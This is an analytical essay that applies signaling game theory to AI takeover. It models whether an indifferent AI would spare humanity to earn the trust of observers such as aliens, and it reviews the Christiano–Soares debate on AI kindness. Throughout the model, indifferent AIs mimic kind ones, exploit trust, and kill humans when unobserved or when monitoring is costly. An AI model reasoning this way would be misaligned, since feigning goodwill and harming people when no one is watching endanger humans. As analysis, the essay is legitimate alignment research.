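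Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general proof. Suppose that a signaler of quality *q* can ask for any amount *z* of some resource, which brings it a benefit *B*(*z*), and that the receiver does best by giving it the amount *ẑ*. To keep the signaler from asking for more, signaling must have some further effect, *T*, on its fitness. Near *ẑ*, every *T* that makes honesty stable has the form

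*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …,

where *B*′ and *B*″ are the first and second derivatives of *B*, and *ε* is any positive number. When *T* is added to *B*, the slope and curvature of *B* cancel out. Close to *ẑ*, the signaler's fitness is then

*B*(*ẑ*) + *D*(*q*) − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)².

The last term penalizes asking for more or less than *ẑ*, which keeps the signaler honest. *D*(*q*) is the effect of the signal on an honest signaler, who asks for exactly *ẑ* and so escapes the penalty. It can be negative, zero or positive, so an honest signal can be costly, free or even beneficial in itself. The algebra is messier when costs and benefits multiply instead of adding up, as when a display lowers a male's chance of survival but raises his mating success, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial.

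This shows where Grafen's argument fails. His equations describe how a male's costs change if he advertises slightly more, but you can't work out a total from a rate of change alone, just as you can't work out a road's height above sea level from its steepness. Grafen got a total by assuming that the worst males don't advertise and bear no cost. If costs rise with advertising from there, every better male must incur some cost. Penn and Számadó grant that the assumption may be realistic, but they object that the cost follows from it and not from the requirement that signals be honest.

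The peacock's train may be a poor example of a handicap. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones.

Grafen later helped develop a more modest theory. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, accept that honest signals can be almost free, and ask when they become extravagant. They start with a trait, such as a bird's tail, whose best length for ordinary purposes increases with the bird's quality. If it increases steeply, a strong male's tail would be much too long for a weak male, so strong males hardly need to exaggerate. If it increases only slightly, a weak male loses little by faking, and strong males have to grow much longer tails to stand out. In their model, halving this rate of increase doubles the exaggeration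 that the best males approach, so honest signals range continuously from almost free ones to costly handicaps.

This is quite different from what Zahavi claimed, since the males in this model gain nothing from waste as such. But it keeps one part of his idea, that honest signalers can avoid the cost only if something else makes the signal costly for a cheat. When a signal costs everyone the same, honest signalers have to bear a cost at least as large as what a cheat would gain from it.

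### When some cheats get through

Crying can still be partly informative when it costs too little to keep healthy chicks quiet. Suppose the cost falls to 0.1 and one chick in ten is needy. If parents fed every chick that cried, all the healthy ones would cry, and parents would do better to ignore crying. Healthy chicks would then have no reason to cry, which would make crying worth heeding again. The two sides can settle into a hybrid equilibrium, a stable outcome in which some untrustworthy agents imitate the trustworthy ones, so the act only partly reveals who is trustworthy.

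With these numbers, all the needy chicks cry and so do four in nine of the healthy ones. A chick that cries has a 20 percent chance of being needy, compared with 10 percent for chicks overall, which is just enough to make feeding it as good for the parent as keeping the food. Parents feed half the chicks that cry, so healthy chicks neither gain nor lose by crying, because a 50 percent chance of a net gain of 0.2 exactly offsets the 0.1 cost of crying.

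Partial honesty may be more common than full honesty. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 random versions of the game in which chicks had both a costly cry and a low-cost one. In the vast majority, populations were more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium with the low-cost cry than full honesty with the costly one. The hybrid equilibrium became hard to reach only when the low-cost cry had almost no cost. The simulations left out mutation and chance, so they are at best a rough guide to nature.

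Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, find a hybrid equilibrium in recommendation letters. Students are equally likely to be strong or typical, and the professor knows which, but the employer does not. The professor gains 10 if a strong student is hired and 6 if a typical one is. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one. Writing a strong letter takes effort that lowers the professor's payoff by 4, while a weak letter takes none. If employers hired everyone with a strong letter, the professor would write one for every student. Strong letters would separate students completely only if the effort lowered the professor's payoff by between 6 and 10.

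At a cost of 4, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half the typical ones. A strong letter therefore raises the employer's estimate of the probability that the student is strong from 1/2 to 2/3. At 2/3, the employer expects to break even by hiring, and hires two times in three. The professor then gains nothing by writing more strong letters for typical students, because the expected benefit of each one, 6 × 2/3, equals its cost of 4.

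Now suppose that an AI system cuts the professor's effort from 4 to 1. If employers kept hiring at the same rate, the professor would write strong letters for everyone, and employers would learn to disregard them. In the new hybrid equilibrium, employers hire on a strong letter only one time in six, since 6 × 1/6 = 1. The professor still writes strong letters for half the typical students, so a strong letter is as informative as before but much less likely to get anyone a job. A strong student's chance falls from 2/3 to 1/6, and the professor's expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3 even though writing has become easier. By the same arithmetic, a strong letter that took no effort would never get anyone hired.

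Signals that can vary in size are less fragile. If AI halved the cost of studying, a four-year degree would no longer separate workers, because the less able could get one for $40,000. But employers could ask for more years of study, and any requirement between five and ten years would separate them again. If AI instead made studying as easy for the less able as for the able, no requirement would separate them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo likewise distinguish technologies that remove the difference in costs, which destroy the signal, from those that halve everyone's costs, which leave it somewhat informative.

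### Cheap talk and silence

Messages that are free for anyone to send and impossible to check, which economists call cheap talk, can still carry information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the value of cheap talk depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. For example, an adviser might know how much money a project needs, from 0 to 100, and want it to get 10 more than that, while the funder wants to pay exactly what it needs. If the funder believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them all, so the funder can't rely on them.

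The adviser can still tell the truth about whether the project needs more or less than 30. The funder, who considers every figure equally likely, then pays the average for that range, which is 65 for "more" and 15 for "less". If the project needs exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is halfway between those payments, so either answer is equally good. If it needs less, the adviser would rather get 15, and if it needs more, 65. The adviser can therefore be honest when giving a vague answer, but not a precise one. But if the adviser wanted at least 25 more than the project needed, the funder would learn nothing from the adviser.

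*Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) shows that honest, low-cost signals can evolve between animals with opposed interests if they meet repeatedly, because an animal that lies risks losing credibility in later encounters.

Not signaling can also be informative. In 2002 Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To described countersignaling, in which people of middling quality signal and the best don't. For example, the newly rich may flaunt their money while families with old fortunes do not. This can happen when observers have other information about quality. Suppose an employer offers 100 to applicants it thinks are excellent, 60 to those it thinks are average and nothing to those it thinks are poor. Excellent applicants always have glowing references, average ones have them 30 percent of the time, and poor ones never do. A certificate costs a poor applicant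 70 and anyone else 15.

If only average applicants get the certificate, the employer will offer 60 to anyone who has one. It will assume that an applicant without one is excellent if their reference is glowing and poor if it isn't. An average applicant then makes 45 with the certificate and expects 30 without it. A poor applicant would lose 10 by getting it. An excellent applicant makes 100 without it and would make 45 with it, because the employer would take them for average. So lacking a signal is not always a bad sign, but the employer can tell the best applicants from the worst only by their references.

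### Ability and goodwill

Waste can be good evidence of what people are able to do without being evidence of what they intend. A man who burns a pile of banknotes in public proves that he had money to spare, but not that he keeps his promises, because the fire costs an honest rich man and a dishonest one the same amount.

Generosity can have the same limitation. Herbert Gintis, Eric Alden Smith and Samuel Bowles argued in 2001 that people may provide benefits for their whole group, such as meat for a feast, because this advertises their quality as mates, allies or rivals. High-quality members sacrifice less by doing so, and others who notice seek them out. In their model, members of the group never deal with one another twice, so without the rewards of signaling no one would have a reason to contribute. But a feast reveals only that the hunter is strong or skillful, and a ruthless hunter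 with the same skill would provide one too. A useless or harmful feat could also display that skill. Gintis and his colleagues suggest that helpful displays may have spread because groups that used them did better than others.

An act reveals goodwill only if people of goodwill lose less by it, or gain more from it, than others do. Suppose a gift costs $1,000 and earns the giver a better reputation, worth $600. A selfish person keeps the money. Someone who also values the recipients' benefit at $500 makes the gift. At any cost between $600 and $1,100, only the second person gives. If the gift cost $100 and earned the same reputation, both would give.

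Some acts provide evidence of both ability and goodwill. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's example, a detailed apology proves that the offender understands what went wrong, and the effort suggests that they value the relationship. But someone who understood the harm and didn't care about it might write the same apology if forgiveness was worth the effort.

Intentions can also change how much a person gains from being trusted. Suppose a newcomer has to spend 30 on a ceremony to join a community, where members gain 10 a year from dealing with one another. Someone who plans to stay for ten years will pay, and someone who plans to leave after one will not. Paying is then evidence that a newcomer plans to stay, even if the ceremony is a complete waste. But a newcomer who plans to steal 200 as soon as the others trust him gains more from joining than the honest one, who can expect only 100 over ten years.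 The thief would therefore pay any price that the honest newcomer would.

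## A model of an AI that can spare humanity at almost no cost

An indifferent AI that plans to cheat its future partners is much like the thief who pays to join a community, except that sparing humanity may take less than a billionth of what the AI owns. A simple illustrative model shows what observers could learn from the AI's decision to spare humanity. The model's costs come from the estimates for a Dyson swarm, and its other numbers are invented.

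### What each type of AI gains

An AI chooses whether to spare humans or destroy them, and an observer who later learns of the choice decides whether to trust the AI. Let *c* be the cost of sparing humans, *R* the expected value of being trusted, and *v* the value that a well-disposed AI places on human survival for its own sake, each as a fraction of the AI's resources. Assume that *v* is greater than *c*, so a well-disposed AI would spare humans even if no one would learn of its choice. Assume too that well-disposed AIs are trustworthy and indifferent ones are not, although an AI that cares about the weak may not be honest with its equals.

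| The AI's type and choice | Payoff if observers trust it | Payoff if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, spares humans | *R* − *c* | −*c* |
| Indifferent, destroys humans | *R* | 0 |
| Well-disposed, spares humans | *R* + *v* − *c* | *v* − *c* |
| Well-disposed, destroys humans | *R* | 0 |

Suppose the AI thinks it has a 1 percent chance of ever meeting an observer, whose trust would increase its resources by 10 percent. *R* is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If observers trust all AIs that spared their humans and no others, an indifferent AI gets *R* − *c* by sparing them and nothing by destroying them, so it spares them whenever *R* exceeds *c*.

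If the AI gives up only the sunlight that falls on Earth, *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and *R* is about 2.2 million times larger. Both types spare humans, so an observer who gave the AI a 10 percent chance of being trustworthy beforehand still gives it 10 percent afterward.

A more wasteful swarm raises *c*, the cost of sparing humans, almost 90,000-fold to 4 × 10⁻⁵. But *R* is still 25 times *c*, so the types pool again.

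### What a credible gift has to cost

The condition that separated able workers from less able ones applies here too. The gift must cost more than an indifferent AI gains from it, which is *R*, and less than a well-disposed AI gains, which is *R* + *v*:

*R* < *c* < *R* + *v*.

A credible gift must therefore be larger than what an impostor could gain from being trusted. With *R* at 0.001, the AI would have to give away more than a thousandth of its resources, or over 4 million of the 4 billion galaxies within reach. Leaving Earth its sunlight would distinguish a kind AI from an impostor only if *R* were below 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If an observer's trust is still worth a tenth of the AI's resources, the AI would have to estimate its chance of meeting an observer at less than one in 220 million.

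The upper limit also matters, because a well-disposed AI will make a gift that costs 0.002 only if it values what humans get from it at more than 0.001. An AI that cared about humans a thousandth as much would still spare them but would not give them millions of galaxies. Observers who waited for a credible gift would therefore distrust some well-disposed AIs.

The AI also can't make its kindness credible by wasting resources on it. A permanent open belt in the swarm would use up 0.7 percent of the collecting area, but a well-designed swarm would give humans the same sunlight with almost no loss of resources. A well-disposed AI gets *v* either way, so it has no more reason than an indifferent one to leave the belt open. Neither would give up 0.007 to gain *R*, which is only 0.001. For the signal to be credible, the extra resources must produce something that only a well-disposed AI values.

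So far both types have gained equally from being trusted. Suppose instead that an indifferent AI could exploit an observer's trust to double its resources, while a well-disposed AI would still gain only 10 percent from honest trade. If the chance of meeting an observer is 1 percent, trust is worth 0.01 to the indifferent AI and 0.001 to the well-disposed one. A credible gift would have to cost more than 0.01, and a well-disposed AI would make it only if it valued the result for its own sake at more than 0.009.

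### Suspicious observers

If both types spare humans, it isn't clear why observers would reward them for it. Suppose that out of every 100 AIs, 10 are well-disposed and 90 are indifferent, and that observers trust an AI only if they are more than 50 percent confident that it is well-disposed. If every AI spares its humans, observers remain only 10 percent confident in each AI and trust none of them, so indifferent AIs have no reason to spare anyone. But if only the well-disposed AIs spare their humans, observers can be certain that any AI that does so is well-disposed and will trust it, which gives indifferent AIs a reason to spare humans too.

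The two sides can settle into a hybrid equilibrium in which 10 of the 90 indifferent AIs, or about 11 percent, spare humans. The 10 well-disposed AIs do too, so observers are 50 percent confident that an AI that spared its humans is well-disposed, and are willing either to trust it or not. Indifferent AIs must also be willing either to spare humans or not, which requires the expected reward for sparing them to equal the cost. The probability that observers trust an AI that spared its humans is therefore *c*/*R*, about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 2.2 million. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* finds the same ratio in a simplified version of Spence's model, where the probability that employers heed a degree equals its cost to a less able worker divided by the gain in pay.

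The 11 percent doesn't depend on *c*. The same share of indifferent AIs spares humans whether doing so costs 4 × 10⁻⁵ or 0.0009, but observers trust 4 percent of the AIs that spare humans at the lower cost and 90 percent at the higher one. The indifferent AIs stop sparing humans only when *c* passes 0.001. As with recommendation letters, a lower cost leaves the evidence as good as before but makes observers act on it less often.

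This shows that the reputation argument is circular. Its sixth step requires that *p* × *d* × *V* exceed *c*, where *d* is the improvement in the AI's chance of being believed and *p* × *V* is what the model calls *R*. If the AI gives up only Earth's sunlight, *d* can be tiny, but its size depends on how many indifferent AIs have made the same calculation. If they gained much by sparing humans, more of them would do it, and it would be weaker evidence. Once observers take this into account, *d* falls to *c*/*R*, and the indifferent AI gains only as much as it gives up.

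Humans still benefit, because 20 of the 100 AIs now spare them, and only 10 would have without an audience. In general, the share of AIs that spare humans is the share that are well-disposed divided by the confidence that observers demand, up to 100 percent. Humans therefore do worse when observers demand more confidence. If an observer would lose 99 times as much by trusting an indifferent AI as it could gain by trusting a well-disposed one, it should demand 99 percent confidence, and only about one indifferent AI in 900 would then spare its humans.

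Raising the reward would not by itself lead more indifferent AIs to spare humans. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a message in which humans ask aliens to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well, and promise to do the same for any AI the aliens create. If better treatment means trusting the AI, and the aliens are as suspicious as the observers above, doubling *R* halves the rate at which they grant that trust, so 11 percent of indifferent AIs still spare humans.

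The rule would work if the aliens followed it regardless of what they thought of the AI's character. Every AI could then count on the full reward and would spare its humans, though nine out of ten of them would be untrustworthy. The aliens might prefer to promise something that an untrustworthy AI couldn't abuse, such as leaving its territory alone.

### How fragile the hybrid equilibrium is

It is hard to imagine observers who trust one AI in 2.2 million at random. Even in birds, random responses are difficult to confirm. In Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013), the biologist Hugh Drummond describes blue-footed boobies that ignore a begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then suddenly feed it. This may be partial trust, or, as he points out, the parents may just be waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up.

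AIs and observers who learned by trial and error would probably not reach the hybrid equilibrium either, since Kane and Zollman found that it is hard to reach when a signal costs almost nothing. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2024) added chance to a simulation of a similar game. The simulated populations tended toward the hybrid equilibrium but often swung widely around it, so the 11 percent would be a rough average at best.

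The figure of one in 2.2 million makes more sense as the AI's estimate of the chance that its observer will be impressed. But an AI that knows nothing about aliens has little reason to choose such a low estimate. Suppose one observer in a million is gullible and trusts any AI that spared its humans. That alone makes sparing humans worth 10⁻⁹ to an indifferent AI, more than twice the cost. All 90 indifferent AIs then spare their humans, and careful observers, who know this, trust none of them.

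A low *c* helps humans, because at a higher value, such as 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than one observer in 25 would have to be gullible for the AI to gain by sparing humanity. The calculation must also subtract any observers who would trust only an AI that had destroyed its makers. If these were as common as the gullible ones, the two groups would cancel out.

The hybrid result also assumes that observers trust an AI completely or not at all. Some might trade a little with a doubtful partner and more with a reliable one. Suppose the AI's reward is proportional to the observer's confidence in it. If every AI spares its humans, each gets 10 percent of *R*, or 10⁻⁴, while a known killer gets nothing. This reward is larger than both 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, so every AI spares its humans even though observers remain 90 percent sure that it can't be trusted. All-or-nothing trust is more realistic for decisions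 such as whether to let the AI's fleet come within striking distance.

### Observers who trust by default

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 AIs are well-disposed, and that observers still need to be more than 50 percent confident that an AI is well-disposed before they trust it. If every AI spares its humans, observers learn nothing, remain 60 percent confident and trust them all. An AI that destroyed its humans would reveal that it was indifferent and lose *R*. Each indifferent AI therefore gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep 0.001, and humans survive in all 100 cases.

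This depends on what observers would think of an AI that killed, even though no AI does so in this equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* of an MIT game theory course that the usual rule for updating beliefs doesn't determine what to believe after an action that no one was expected to take. Signaling games therefore often have many equilibria, each supported by different beliefs about players who deviate.

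One equilibrium would be disastrous for humans. Suppose every AI destroys its humans, and observers trust every AI by default but would be suspicious of one that spared its humans. If a well-disposed AI cares more about being trusted than about human survival, it will destroy its humans too, and no one will have a reason to change.

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test in 1987 that rules out such outcomes. They imagined a bully who wants to fight wimps but avoid surly people, and who sees only what someone has for breakfast. Surly people like beer and wimps like quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. Everyone might drink beer, in which case the bully learns nothing and fights no one, because nine people in ten are surly. Or everyone might eat quiche, for fear that the bully would take a beer drinker for a wimp. Cho and Kreps thought this fear made no sense. A wimp who can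 eat quiche in peace already has everything he wants, so anyone who switches to beer must be surly.

Their test, called the intuitive criterion, depends on who could gain from an unexpected action. If all AIs destroy their humans and observers trust them, an indifferent AI already has the best outcome it can get. Only a well-disposed AI could gain by sparing humans, so observers should trust one that does, and this equilibrium fails the test. If all AIs spare their humans, an indifferent AI could save *c* by killing them, provided observers still trusted it. A well-disposed AI would lose even then, because *v* is greater than *c*. Observers should conclude that a killer is indifferent, and this belief protects humans. They could not draw this conclusion so easily if some trustworthy AIs were also indifferent to humans.

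### When looking is costly or the evidence is unclear

An observer that has to travel to Earth or search through old records may not bother to check what an AI did. Denti (2021), in *Costly monitoring in signaling games*, points out that an observer who is already sure what someone did will not make any effort, however small, to find out. If every AI spares its humans, observers have no reason to check. But if no one checks, an indifferent AI can destroy its humans without being found out.

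The result is another hybrid equilibrium. Suppose an observer gains 1 by trusting a well-disposed AI, loses 1 by trusting an indifferent one, and gives up 0.001 to check. Checking is worthwhile only if at least one AI in a thousand has killed its humans. Since 40 percent of AIs are indifferent, one in 400 indifferent AIs kills its humans. Checking one AI in 2.2 million is enough to deter the other indifferent AIs, because an AI that is caught loses 2.2 million times what it saved by killing them.

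If checking cost less, indifferent AIs would kill their humans less often. Denti proves a similar result for the breakfast game, where everyone drinks beer in the limit as the cost of checking goes to zero. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) extends this kind of stability to many other pooling equilibria, provided that checking costs little enough. If checking cost more than 0.4, however, observers would not check even if every indifferent AI killed its humans, so every indifferent AI would kill them.

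A more serious problem arises if well-disposed AIs care so little about humans that *v* is less than *c*. Every AI might then destroy its humans, and observers, knowing this, would never look. An AI that spared its humans would get no credit because no one would notice. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2018) argue in *Signaling with costly acquisition of signals* that when signals are costly to observe, economists should give more prominence to the outcome in which everyone sends the minimum signal. When *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, even very slight goodwill is enough to avoid this outcome, but it might not be enough early on, when sparing humans might take a large part of the AI's power.

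Observers who do look may also find the evidence unclear. Humans might have died in a nuclear war before the AI could protect them, and an observer who found no survivors might not know whom to blame. Suppose that one AI in a thousand, of either type, loses its humans this way. Among a million AIs, 600 well-disposed ones and 400 indifferent ones would have no humans left. An AI without humans would then be 60 percent likely to be trustworthy, so observers would trust it, and indifferent AIs could kill without penalty. Once about 200 of the 400,000 indifferent AIs have killed their humans on purpose, observers are only 50 percent confident in an AI without humans, and killing is no longer safe.

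That is still very few killers. But if 99.9 percent of AIs were well-disposed, then out of every million AIs, 999 well-disposed ones would have lost their humans by accident, and only 1,000 would be indifferent. Practically all of the indifferent ones could kill their humans and still get the benefit of the doubt. Default trust therefore protects humans best when it is fairly weak.

### How much the AI expects from its audience

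In every version of the model, an indifferent AI has no reason to spare humans if *R* is less than *c*. When only Earth's sunlight is at stake, *R* would have to be 2.2 million times smaller than 0.001 to fall below *c*. If *c* were 4 × 10⁻⁵, the AI would need to see at least a one in 2,500 chance of meeting an observer whose trust was worth a tenth of its resources. If sparing humans delayed it by a month, an AI that discounted the future by 3 percent a year could lose 0.25 percent of the value it expects. That is more than an *R* of 0.001, so the AI would destroy humans even if every observer would hold that against it.

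An AI might also expect to meet many observers, one after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied this with a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, each in a different town. A rival that enters gains half a unit if the store gives way and loses half a unit if the store fights. A weak store loses one unit by fighting and gains more than that whenever a rival stays out. A strong store prefers fighting to giving way. Rivals initially think there is a 10 percent chance the store is strong.

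A weak store would fight any rival as long as more than four were left, counting the current one. Rivals know this and stay out until only three remain. They don't learn whether the store is strong, because a weak one would also fight. If the store failed to fight even once, that would prove it was weak, and all later rivals would move in. Even if the initial chance that the store was strong were one in a thousand, rivals would stay out while more than ten were left.

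A long series of observers could protect humans in the same way, even if few AIs were well-disposed. In the single-encounter model, suspicious observers led only 11 percent of indifferent AIs to spare their humans. With many encounters ahead, almost all of them might do so, since one killing would ruin their reputation with every later observer. But the chain store's rivals fear the same behavior they have seen from it in other towns. An observer who wants to trade with an AI needs to know whether it will keep a bargain, and may not think that a long record of leaving humans alone shows that it will.

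This kind of protection weakens as fewer encounters remain. A weak store becomes more likely to give way as it runs out of rivals to impress, and an AI could likewise destroy its humans once it expected few more encounters. The same danger arises if the AI gradually becomes convinced that it is alone, because its restraint depends on how likely it thinks observers are, not on whether they exist.

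If the AI lowered its estimate from 1 percent to one in a billion, *R* would fall to 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. Only well-disposed AIs would still spare their humans.

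## What sparing or destroying humans would reveal about an AI's values

Real AIs might not divide neatly into those that care about humans and those that don't. Concern for others comes in degrees, which psychologists express as a welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight an agent gives another's benefit relative to its own. In *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025), an agent acts so as to maximize

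own welfare + *w* × the other's welfare,

where *w* is the ratio. An agent with no other motive therefore helps whenever *w* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the other and *c* is the cost to itself.

Suppose Alice can either keep $5 or give it up so that Bob gets $10. She gives it up if her *w* toward Bob is above 0.5. Her choice shows whether her *w* is above or below 0.5, but not by how much. As Qi and colleagues point out, someone who won't give you their coat on a cold night may value your warmth only a little less than their own, or may want you to freeze. In the second case, *w* is negative, meaning the person would give something up to harm you.

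### A very low threshold

To apply this to an AI, we have to measure its welfare and humans' welfare on a common scale. Any scale is debatable, but suppose survival is worth as much to humans as everything the AI owns is to the AI, so *b* is 1. If the AI loses only Earth's sunlight by sparing humans, *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sparing them then shows only that the AI's *w* is above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and killing them shows that it is below that.

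A business partner would need the AI to care much more than this. If the AI could gain 1 by taking 10 from its partner, concern for the partner would stop it only if the weight *w* it gave the partner's interests were above 0.1, which is about 220 million times the weight that sparing humans reveals.

Observers would learn much more from an AI killing humans than from it sparing them, because killing them would rule out every weight on human welfare of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ or more. *Rational information search in welfare-tradeoff cognition* (Quillien, 2023) explains the same contrast in people. You learn little about how much someone values you from whether they hold a door for you, compared with whether they would give you a kidney. But if someone knowingly does you great harm for a trivial gain, the only explanation is that they give your welfare little weight.

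When an AI would have to give up a lot to spare humans, sparing them reveals more about its values than killing them does. An AI in a race with an equal rival might lose a third of what it would otherwise have had by pausing for a month to protect humans. If it killed them to avoid that loss, observers would learn only that its *w* was below a third, which is also true of many AIs that care a good deal about humans. If it paused, they would learn that its *w* was above a third. To interpret the choice, observers would therefore need to know when the AI made it and how much power it had then.

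When people don't know how much a giver has, a larger gift can make the giver look worse. In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues had people judge imaginary givers who had either $20 or $100. When people weren't told which amount the giver had, they thought someone who gave them $25 cared about them less than someone who gave $20, because the $25 gift revealed that the giver had $100. Similarly, an AI that built humans a second Earth might seem less generous than one that only left them the first, if the construction revealed that it controlled a star.

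### Why killing is stronger evidence

Suppose an observer gives an AI a 50 percent chance of being trustworthy. Suppose also that trustworthy AIs spare humans 99 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones 90 percent of the time. If the AI spares humans, the likelihood ratio is 99/90, or 1.1, and the observer's confidence that it is trustworthy rises to 52 percent. If it kills them, the ratio is 1/10, and that confidence falls to 9 percent.

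As when the billionaire left no tip, the fall in confidence is much larger than the rise because killing is much rarer than sparing. On these figures, the observer finds living humans in about 19 cases out of 20 and gains two points of confidence each time. In the remaining case it loses 41 points. The gains and losses have to balance on average, because an observer that expected to end up more confident after looking should already be more confident.

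Untrustworthy AIs spare humans so often in this example partly because they expect to be observed. Suppose only 20 percent of them would do it if they thought no one would find out, perhaps because they were curious about humans or cared about them slightly. Finding humans alive would then raise the observer's confidence to 83 percent instead of 52. Because the humans look the same either way, the observer can't tell whether an AI spared them out of concern or because it calculated that doing so would benefit it.

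Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Qi and colleagues say they measure the sum of a person's motives toward someone else, which include direct concern and an interest in social norms and reputation. If an AI expects to gain *r* from a better reputation, it will spare humans whenever *w* × *b* + *r* is greater than *c*. With *r* at 0.001, any *w* above about −0.001 is enough. An AI that would give up a two-thousandth of its resources to see humans dead would still leave them alone, because it would lose more than that by killing them. So sparing humans doesn't even show that an AI isn't hostile to them if it expects an audience.

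An observer would want to know what the AI would have done without an audience. In a similar example from Quillien, a friend gives you an expensive concert ticket for a date when you know she has to be at a conference, so you may wonder whether she bought it for you or for herself. The concert will be just as good either way, but only a ticket she bought for you shows that she would spend that much on you.

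### Would an AI care even a little?

An observer's conclusion should also depend on how common slight concern for humans is among AIs. Christiano and Soares argued about this online. Christiano used "kindness" to mean respect for the preferences of existing weak agents, and measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on them. He said humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be only about $100 a year. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be roughly 90 percent sure that an AI would not spend even a trillionth, and asked why it should be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species observed so far.

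Christiano argued that such slight kindness takes too few resources for natural selection or training to remove it. If an AI's preferences are a jumble of many drives, there are also more chances for one of them to be kindness. One objection is that humans single out kindness after the fact because they happen to have it, and any species might assume that its own quirks are common. Christiano agreed that expecting AIs to like art would be this kind of mistake, but argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind, whatever the species' own quirks are.

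Others explain human kindness as an accident of evolution, such as an attachment to babies that spread to other creatures. Christiano replied that training could also produce kindness by accident, since it makes AIs imitate people and rewards them for seeming kind. He found the most persuasive counterargument to be that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become smarter, which might eventually remove any kindness. But he thought this would happen only if kindness made an AI do worse in training.

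Soares accepted that people alive today might well have an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to fulfill humans' preferences in precisely the right way. His main reply was that most of the many ways to care about weak agents would turn out badly for humans. An AI might grant every wish, in which case only the people who wished most carefully would survive. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

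He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if humans met a young alien species, they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. A small preference can therefore go unsatisfied, even when satisfying it would take very few resources, because those resources could serve a similar but stronger preference.

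Christiano answered that most people trying to help someone will notice if their help is unwelcome and try something else. A helper, he said, doesn't need a full theory of what the other person would want on reflection to know not to kill them. Soares was more worried about creatures that agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange made him somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep humans alive and alter them to suit itself.

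Oliver Habryka thought that after long reflection, an AI or he himself might no longer care about the beings who happen to exist now. He compared this concern to concern for the gods, which people gave up without feeling that they had become cruel. Christiano doubted that humans would lose 99 percent of their kindness by thinking for longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They suggest that an AI that cared slightly about "people" might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. It might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. Even an AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might still want to remove its most painful parasites.

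Soares's argument is more convincing about the quality of human life than about survival. Most creatures that can express a preference would rather not die, so many crude forms of concern would keep humans alive even if they got nearly everything else wrong. Observers who found humans alive therefore could not tell which form of concern the AI had. Christiano's comparison with humans also has a weakness. Humans do spend more than a millionth of their resources protecting animals, but they spend far more raising animals to eat. An AI could likewise devote a small share of its resources to kindness and still kill humans for something it wanted more.

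Estimates vary widely. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care about humans or because others would reward them. He gives about a 30 percent chance that the motive would be large, meaning they would use more than a thousandth of their resources to do so. If every AI with at least a small motive spared humans and no others did, seeing an AI spare humans would raise the probability that its motive was large from 30 percent to only about 35 percent.

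One of Greenblatt's readers estimated a 1 percent chance that training would leave an AI with suitable preferences, a 1 percent chance that it would spare humans because of a bargain with humans in some parallel history who had kept control of their AI, and a 5 to 10 percent chance that it would spare them because of dealings with aliens. On those figures, if an AI spared humans, there would be only about a one in ten chance that it did so out of its own concern for them.

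### Kindness to the weak and reliability toward equals

Even an observer that knew the AI cared about humans might not know whether to trust it. People give less weight to those they aren't close to, and a devoted father may cheat strangers. Similarly, the weight *w* that an AI gives to humans' welfare may differ from its *w* for aliens or other AIs. Keeping agreements may not depend on *w* at all, since a merchant who feels nothing for his customers may still pay his debts.

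Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of their supplement. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief. They think AIs could likewise take everything humans own and still respect one another's property, "without any tension or contradiction". Humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect the property of people from other cultures. AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting their minds, and would then have less need to judge by past behavior.

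If they are right, killing humans is much weaker evidence than it first seemed. The observer's confidence fell to 9 percent because only one trustworthy AI in a hundred killed its humans. Suppose instead that eight in a hundred do, because they keep their agreements but don't care about humans. Killing then lowers the observer's confidence from 50 to 44 percent, and sparing humans hardly changes it.

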